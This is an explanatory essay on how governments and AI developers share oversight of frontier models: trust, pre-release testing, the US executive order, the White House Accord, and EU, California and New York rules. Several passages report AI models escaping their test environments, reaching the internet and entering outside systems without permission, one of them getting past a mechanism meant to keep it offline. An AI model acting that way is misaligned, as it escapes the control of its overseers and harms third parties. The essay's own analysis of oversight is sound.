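# How governments and technology companies can oversee AI together, and the trust this requires

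## What joint oversight is and why it needs trust

Joint oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that governments and AI companies both take part in testing, monitoring or restricting AI systems. Most joint oversight concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same frontier model can write a school essay, repair a program, look for weaknesses in a bank's software and discuss virology, so its dangers are hard to predict from its intended use. A small number of developers train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

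### What overseeing a model involves

Much of the work comes before release. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders ask an unreleased model for help with, say, breaking into a network or growing a pathogen. They also try to get past its safeguards, the measures that should stop it from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. A trick that gets past them is called a jailbreak. Testers often want to measure "uplift", how much further a person gets with the model than without it. There is no settled way to measure it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking public comments on draft practices until 22 February 2027.

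Testing can continue once customers have the model. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes agreements between a US government testing center and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover assessments before and after release. Developers also monitor their own systems, looking for customers who misuse a model and for models that do things nobody asked for. Incident reporting means telling an authority, or other developers, when something has gone wrong. Incidents can happen before a model has any customers, and NIST has published practices for handling them during training and evaluation. The last resort is to restrict release by delaying a model, withholding it, or giving it first to a few trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure and need time to repair their software.

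ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI safety to car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. To test an unreleased AI model in a similar way, a government needs the developer to hand it over, and in the United States developers do that by voluntary agreement.

### What each side holds

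Developers have the models, including versions the public never sees. They employ the engineers who know how a model came to behave as it does, and they keep logs of what users tried and how the model responded. An outside tester who is given a login for two weeks sees only a small part of this.

Governments have classified intelligence about who might misuse a model and how far along those people are. A company can find out whether its model answers questions about nerve agents, but it usually won't know which answer would give a particular group the one step it is missing. Governments also have the legal power to fine, compel and forbid, while a company can only close a customer's account. Governments have a public mandate as well, a point Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, made in 2023 when he said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework".

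Governments and technology companies do not meet as equals. Bronwen Maddox, director of the London think tank Chatham House, wrote that governments mostly join the discussion "too late or too poorly staffed to be seen as equals" in her foreword to the think tank's essay collection *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024). She added that states are nonetheless politically accountable for many decisions that companies now make.

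Combining the two kinds of knowledge requires trust, because each side has to share something that could hurt it. A developer that shares an unreleased model risks a leak to competitors, and one that shares its incident logs risks a fine or a scandal. An agency that explains why it fears a certain chemical question may expose a source.

### Trust and its three grounds

Trust is one party's willingness to depend on another that could harm it, because it expects the other not to. This definition follows Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which later management research has built on. They add that this willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They also distinguish trust from the act of taking a risk. A company that sends its model to an agency takes a risk, but it may do so because refusing looked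 worse, not because it trusts the agency.

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of why people trust and reduced the many answers to three:

- Ability is skill within a particular domain. An agency that is excellent at judging cyberattacks has not thereby shown that it can judge pathogens.
- Benevolence, or goodwill, is the belief that the other party wants to do one good for reasons beyond its own profit.
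- Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles one finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not qualify, since a firm may pursue profit at any cost with perfect consistency.

Each can be high while the others are low, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. On this account, their importance also changes over time. Integrity matters most at the start, when a newcomer can ask others about a party's record but has little direct experience with that party. Goodwill matters more as that experience grows.

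Predictability is different from trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone knows what this boss will do, so nobody brings bad news. Incident reporting can fail in the same way if a developer is sure that a regulator will punish every honest report.

The model describes one person's trust in another inside an organisation, so it has limits when applied to institutions. Ministries and companies change their staff, their leaders and sometimes their policy overnight, and an institution may not be able to feel goodwill at all. Goodwill between institutions is best understood as a modest expectation that the other side will give some weight to one's interests when it could get away with ignoring them.

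A company can trust a government overseer's goodwill while doubting its ability. The US testing center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI trusts the center's intentions but doubts its ability, since a company would hardly lobby to enlarge a center it thought hostile and would have little reason to if it thought the center fully able. The request doesn't prove this, because in 2025 OpenAI had also asked Washington to override pending state AI laws, and a stronger federal tester might help that cause. A developer could also have the opposite concern, trusting an intelligence agency's skill but worrying about what else the agency might do with a model that finds software flaws.

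### Verification

Verification means checking a party's claims without relying on its word. If a developer says that its new model refuses to write malware, an agency can trust the statement, or it can verify it by obtaining the model and trying to make it write malware. Mingyan Liu draws much the same distinction between "institutional faith" and "verifiable evidence" in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

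In practice, a check tends to move the need for trust elsewhere. The agency that tests for malware must still trust that it received the model the developer will sell, and the developer must trust the test. Liu's example is Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the US government's classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside party is in a position to catch errors. The government gets verification this way, but the developer must largely take the verdict on trust.

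### Shared threat understanding

Two parties can trust each other and still guard against different harms. Shared threat understanding is agreement on which harms matter, how likely and severe they are, and what evidence would show this. It is easier to explain in five parts, with a model that is very good at finding software flaws as the running example.

A government may want to keep an AI model from criminals and also want its own country's firms to stay ahead of foreign ones, and these goals can conflict. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives both goals to the US testing center, which is to evaluate dangerous capabilities and also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In the last essay of the collection by Krasodomski and colleagues, Mira Lane and Stacey King warn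 that governments suspicious of transnational technology firms may turn to protectionist policies, which would damage trust between business and government.

The center's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". When Britain set its own institute's focus in 2025, it named the same risks and added fraud and child sexual abuse. Neither set of examples mentions models escaping their makers' control, which ABC News found increasingly worries the American public. The word "demonstrable" also leaves open what to do about a harm that nobody has yet been able to demonstrate.

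Governments and developers each tend to have only part of the information needed to estimate how likely an harm is. The chance that someone uses a model to attack a hospital depends on whether anyone is trying, which an intelligence service may know, and on how often the model succeeds at such a task, which the developer may know. The two sides can therefore agree on how bad the attack would be but give estimates of its likelihood that differ by a factor of ten.

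A threshold is the point at which a danger calls for action. In the American scheme, a model that reaches the threshold for cyber capabilities becomes a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists notes that the order does not publicly define this term and that the government keeps the threshold classified. A developer without access to the classified material cannot tell how close its next model is to the threshold.

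Evidence that a model has crossed the line might be a benchmark score, an uplift trial with human volunteers, or a real incident, and these can conflict. If a model helps experts a great deal but novices only a little, the result of a trial depends on which volunteers are chosen.

### The testing bodies

The US testing center, one of three public bodies that recur throughout the subject, is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying in a statement published by the department that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after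 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some agencies have not yet done so, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Under all three names, the center has worked by voluntary agreement. It runs unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

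UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which began in April 2023 with £100 million. It was renamed the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in February 2025. Since July 2026 it has been part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. In one round of tests, it found serious weaknesses that someone could have used to help develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.

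The EU AI Office, founded in May 2024, is part of the European Commission's technology department. Unlike the American and British bodies, it enforces a law, the EU AI Act, which lets it demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: The White House obtains voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
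- September 2023: Eight more companies, Nvidia and Palantir among them, join the commitments.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order that provides for sharing safety test results with the federal government.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and American institutes begin.
- April 2024: Britain and the United States agree to run at least one joint safety test.
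- May 2024: The EU founds its AI Office, and governments at the Seoul summit agree to link their institutes in a network.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order.
- February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces the change from US AI Safety Institute to CAISI.
- September 2025: California enacts the first US state law aimed specifically at the development of frontier models.
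- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on testing and early access that appears as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026).
- June 2026: The Commerce Department requires export licences for certain Anthropic models.
- August 2026: The White House finalises a voluntary testing framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
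- 9 September 2026: California's governor signs two bills on independent audits of AI systems.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and company leaders sign the White House Accord, the voluntary pact that Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
- 12 October 2026: Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials will move.
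- 8 November 2026: ABC News carries a report that CAISSI officials now answer informally to a White House office.

### The positions and the disputed questions

People who agree that governments and developers each lack something disagree about what to do. Some favour voluntary cooperation, through agreements like those the US testing center signs. Others want binding rules and inspectors who can enforce them. Another proposal is to put independent assessors between the two sides, so that neither has to take the other's word. Some want the state itself to lead the development of frontier models, while others want to keep state and industry apart because they fear what the two might do together.

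Evidence can inform much of the choice among these positions. One question is whether trust has to come before cooperation, since people often work with others they distrust when the consequences of cheating would be too severe. Another is whether governments and companies can agree on the threats when each sees different evidence. The record since 2023 helps show whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce, and whether governments have handled early access to models in a way that would lead a company to grant it again. Secrecy rules and competition law also limit what even willing partners may tell each other.

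## The case for voluntary cooperation

In a voluntary arrangement, a developer gives a government early access to its models or adopts agreed safety practices, and no law penalises it for refusing. The Trump administration prefers this to regulation. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that on 29 September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. President Trump begins his June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), by crediting the country's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation".

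Most of the large American developers have signed voluntary agreements, but they may also want other kinds of oversight. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the industry's proposals depended on companies working together and, to an extent, on government regulation. Some developers probably support voluntary agreements because they can have them now, and would accept more.

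### Why its supporters prefer agreements

Supporters first argue that voluntary agreements are faster than legislation. An agreement needs only the parties' signatures, while a law has to pass Congress, and then an agency has to write the detailed rules. Trump and the company leaders signed the White House Accord, a two-page safety pact, about two weeks after the calls for a slowdown.

The testing agreements took much longer. The US testing center opened in November 2023, signed its first two developers in August 2024 and added three more in May 2026. In the 21 months between those two rounds, it had announced no such agreement with Google, whose models were among the most capable. Congress was no faster, and in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* still listed mandatory testing before release among proposed laws.

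A new president can quickly revoke a predecessor's executive orders. Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order he revoked.

One argument for voluntary cooperation is that the developers' engineers know the models best. A legislator who writes a test into law has to guess what future models will be able to do. If officials and engineers design the tests together, they can change them when a new model does something unexpected. But the engineers work for companies that want their models to pass. An engineer who helps set a threshold may know, unlike the officials, that the company's next model falls just below it.

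One argument for voluntary cooperation is that people are more candid when they won't be punished for what they disclose. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into a common brand of router. If the law requires a report and the company can be fined for what it reveals, its lawyers will want to review the draft and may cut it to the minimum the statute requires. Engineers might stop looking for such flaws, since the company can't report what it doesn't know. Under an agreement without penalties, an engineer could call the government's testers the same afternoon. The government agency could also speak more freely, and tell the company which foreign group has been attacking those routers.

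The claim that companies disclose more when cooperation is voluntary is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count what they would have kept secret under a different system. It is a stronger argument against punishing honest reports than against requiring them. A law could require developers to report and protect them from fines when they do.

### The testing agreements

The US testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Its staff would test the models and suggest safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. The US institute and the companies would also research together how to measure dangerous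 capabilities and reduce the risks.

The arrangement gave the institute access and a chance to advise, but the company still decided whether to release a model. Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start". The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every company that builds frontier models.

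The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI narrowed the second gap, although neither round included Meta. They also show how much a willing developer can share. Developers give the center versions of their models with reduced safeguards. The normal version of a model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, which reveals little about whether it could have helped. With a version that rarely refuses, testers can measure the capability itself, then use the normal version to find out how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

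A model with reduced safeguards would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so a company needs a good deal of confidence in the center's security before handing one over.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers with security clearances can compare a model's answers with what intelligence agencies know about real weapons programmes or intrusions.

By the time of the May agreements, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers therefore do hand over models when nobody forces them to, though we can't tell from this total how many tests changed a model or delayed a release.

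OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that testers from the American and British institutes found ways around their protections, and that they fixed these weaknesses once they were told. Supporters of voluntary cooperation hope for this result, because a developer that learns of a flaw privately can fix it before anyone exploits it. But most of what the public knows about these fixes comes from the companies and the testers, and both look good when a test leads to a fix. Neither would have much reason to announce that a developer had ignored a warning.

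### Executive Order 14409

The testing agreements leave open what should happen once a test finds a dangerous capability. Executive Order 14409 sets out some of the next steps for hacking capabilities. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework around those steps.

If a developer's new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the company can ask the government during development whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. A classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, measures the model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides whether the model has reached the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed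 to see its model's results.

If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first of these partners. The order sets no period between the other partners' access and the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still comply.

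A draft in May had allowed 90 days. The White House later shortened that window, and whatever its reasons, a brief one suits a voluntary scheme. Rival developers can release several models in three months, so a company that has to wait that long could lose most of its lead. A company that is free to refuse will do so if taking part sets it back too far. But testers looking for a capability that nobody has seen before may well need more than a month.

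The company and the government then choose the trusted partners together to protect critical infrastructure. A power company that gets the model early can find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals have a similarly powerful tool. Trump also told officials to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to security tools, which can include covered frontier models where appropriate.

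Organisations that are given a powerful tool for finding software flaws may all find the same ones, because they run the same programs. A hundred banks could report the same flaw in the same week, along with many false alarms, to the few volunteers who maintain the program. The order therefore calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to stop members from duplicating one another's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. Deciding the order of repairs is delicate because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was.

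The section on frontier models ends with an assurance to the industry that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing an AI model. This limits only what officials may do under that section. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep the powers that other laws give them. In the same month, the Commerce Department required export licences for certain Anthropic models. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how an order to Anthropic to suspend access to a model might affect other companies' willingness to comply.

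A developer that takes part hands over a very valuable model. The framework is supposed to protect it with rules on confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and how the government may use it. The order itself gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer whose model leaked would have to rely on another law or a separate contract. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. It expected participants to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

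In return, a developer gets closer contact with the agencies that know most about hostile hackers. Three days after the order, Trump signed a related memorandum, NSPM-11, which tells the defence and intelligence agencies to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI, possibly by sharing information and testing systems together. The memorandum also tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so a developer on good terms with them may gain a large customer. Refusing the government's tests could therefore be costly, even though no law requires a company to accept them.

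Officials finished the framework by its August deadline and began talks on the next steps, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). They did not publish it, and a group of advocates asked Trump to release it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

How the order works in practice also depends on a few people. White House offices coordinate its main initiatives, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, has been a central figure, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work in the field. It also notes that power in the White House is somewhat informal and can shift quickly.

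### The White House Accord

The June order deals with models that people might use for hacking. During the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had themselves got into other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own, as Mascellino recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

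On 29 September Trump hosted company leaders at the White House, and that evening he posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social network, Truth Social. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

Six company leaders signed it along with Trump: Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of SpaceXAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign.

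webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
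2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The summer's incidents show what each layer is for. If a model under test finds a way onto the internet, the company should have a monitor that detects it, under the first commitment. The internal team should already have checked that the monitor was switched on and covered that kind of test, and the auditor should have checked the team's work. If the auditor had warned of a gap and the engineers had done nothing, the board committee should have known and pressed them to fix it.

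Deutscher points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. The accord may therefore have changed little for the most careful of them. But existing controls can fail. Deutscher also notes that the OpenAI model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The second and third layers address that kind of failure by requiring people other than the engineers who built a control to test it.

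None of the accord's four layers gives a government agency a role. An auditor checks the company and reports to its board, and the accord does not require anyone to send the findings to the US testing center or the NSA. The president also signed the accord, but on its own it is an agreement about how companies will oversee themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

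The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but that they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump told reporters he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and would name an "AI czar" within days. On Sunday 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Chen reported in *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) that he also named a czar to run it.

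Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry. Trump said it would work with consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as saying that its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI.

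A single office for dealing with companies could help voluntary cooperation. The June order alone involves the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and several White House offices, and a developer with an urgent warning needs to know whom to call. But an office that must both keep the country ahead and help keep its models safe will face conflicts between those goals. If testers asked a developer to hold back a model for another month while a Chinese rival was catching up, the head of the Force would have reasons to side with the developer. A body that only tested models would face less of this conflict.

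### What if a developer says no?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a developer can decline to take part or leave later. The Congressional Research Service put refusal by major developers first among the gaps that the June order's voluntary structure could create. The company most likely to refuse may also be the one whose model most needs testing, so the government could miss a dangerous model even if every careful developer signed up. A developer that is short of money, behind its rivals or unsure of its safeguards has the most to lose from a month's delay and an awkward result.

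The Congressional Research Service also warned that the criteria for covered models could be too narrow. They consider only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The testing agreements partly fill this gap because they cover a range of risks, but they apply only to companies that have signed one.

Its remaining concern about coverage was that the review could be too short to find the risks. Limited funding may make this worse, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. A 30-day test with too few testers may find less than a well-staffed ten-day test.

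Critics also question how far the accord binds the companies that take part. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the agreement states no penalty for breaking it, and that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could comply with the accord and still ask a friendly auditor to examine only its strongest controls.

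When Zuckerberg presented the accord, he said that "this is a start", that it was not the only thing the companies would do, and that the whole industry could accept it, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Stricter terms might have brought in fewer companies, and a weak agreement that includes the least willing developer may do more good than a strong one without it. Amodei, however, said on the same occasion that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

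Supporters can add that refusing to cooperate can hurt a company even when it is legal. Zuckerberg said that the companies wanted to give the public and their customers confidence in the technology, and a bank may hesitate to buy a model whose maker has refused testing. That pressure works only if the bank can find out about the refusal. The accord does not require companies to publish their audits, and without a public version of the August framework, outsiders cannot see exactly what a participating developer has agreed to do. Confidentiality makes companies willing to share secrets, but it also helps a company hide that it has stopped sharing them.

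A mandate would also have gaps. Congress can't easily compel a developer in China, and a company that resents a test can give the testers only as much help as the law requires. But a law would let the government act when an American developer refused a test outright, while under the voluntary framework officials can only try to persuade it.

Developers have good reason to make the voluntary agreements work if they expect Congress to impose tests should the agreements fail. The accord mentions legislation, which reminds them of that possibility. But companies have to believe Congress might act, and Mascellino notes that Trump, who negotiated their promises, has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules. He may have removed one of the better reasons for a reluctant developer to keep cooperating.

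## The case for binding rules and inspection

People who favour binding rules argue that the main weakness of a voluntary scheme is that the developer whose model most needs testing can refuse. They think the state should therefore be able to demand information, inspect models and punish companies that refuse.

The case for binding rules holds even if developers are honest. Suppose a month of government testing would halve a developer's lead over a rival. Its managers may think the test worthwhile and still refuse it, because they expect the rival to skip the test and release first. If the law requires the same month of testing from both companies, neither falls behind the other because of it. Some of the chief executives who said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down may want rules for this reason.

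A law that relies on inspection also needs a separate penalty for refusing to answer a regulator's questions or answering them falsely. If the regulator could fine a company only for releasing a dangerous model, the company would do best to withhold evidence of the danger.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the most developed law of this kind. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to the businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the model's training data.

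The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties are broad, and a company could reasonably ask how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains this in detail. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the law, while one that doesn't sign must still comply and show this some other way. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the Commission, though Meta declined and xAI signed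 only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's AI Office spent the year before August 2026 discussing the signatories' methods with them.

### How the Commission can enforce it

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Suppose its AI Office suspects that a developer's model can break out of the closed environments where the company tests it.

The Office would probably begin by asking for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and name the fines for false or incomplete answers.

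If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Commission can demand access through the kind of interface customers use or by other technical means, including the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The American testers described earlier get access by agreement, whereas in Europe a developer can be fined just for refusing it.

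The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. If the developer offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

The law calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) in the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and losing the European market could cost it more.

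Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools. But he told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a company can get around it by saying it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. The same engineers may have built the new model, and they may test it in the same leaky environment. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has fixed the problem.

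### The first cases and the research exemption

The Commission began gently, with an official saying that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Office then sent developers of the most advanced models around the world formal requests for information about security, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

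Two of the companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent its requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is a small but useful example for supporters of binding rules, because under a purely voluntary arrangement the Office could only have asked again.

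According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI also failed to submit a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May. The duty to report already applied then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting it. The missed report is what advocates of enforcement would expect, though a single case doesn't prove that companies ignore duties nobody can enforce.

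On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's research exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Both sets of break-ins happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

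The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's "entire lifecycle", from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. On that reading, a company can breach the Act before it releases the model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

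Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts still disagreed about how the AI Office could use its powers before a model's release. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale. This works well enough for products like toasters, which can't hurt the public while they are still in the factory, but an AI model can cause harm during testing if it gets onto the internet.

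Each side could find support in the wording. Another clause of the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model reached another company's computers. The companies could answer that the phrase refers to a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and that nobody had planned one. The exemption would also be a weaker defence for any model that was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it.

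If the courts accept the companies' reading, the Commission could still act once a developer puts a model on the market, but it would have much less power over what happens in the laboratory. Investigators may learn a good deal just from which reading the courts accept.

### California and New York

Two American states have laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

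| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report an incident | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Large frontier developers |
| To whom | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
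| How fast | Without undue delay; under the Code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours (to an authority such as the police) if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

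The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. New York's legislature first passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version that cut the fines and dropped the ban.

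California's law may matter more for making a company's own safety promises enforceable. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. The state doesn't have to know in advance which tests a future model will need, because the company chooses the tests and is then legally bound to run them. But a company can write a framework so vague that it is easy to follow.

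Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries give California information about the period before release, which is in dispute in Europe. But neither state can demand a model and test it, as the Commission can.

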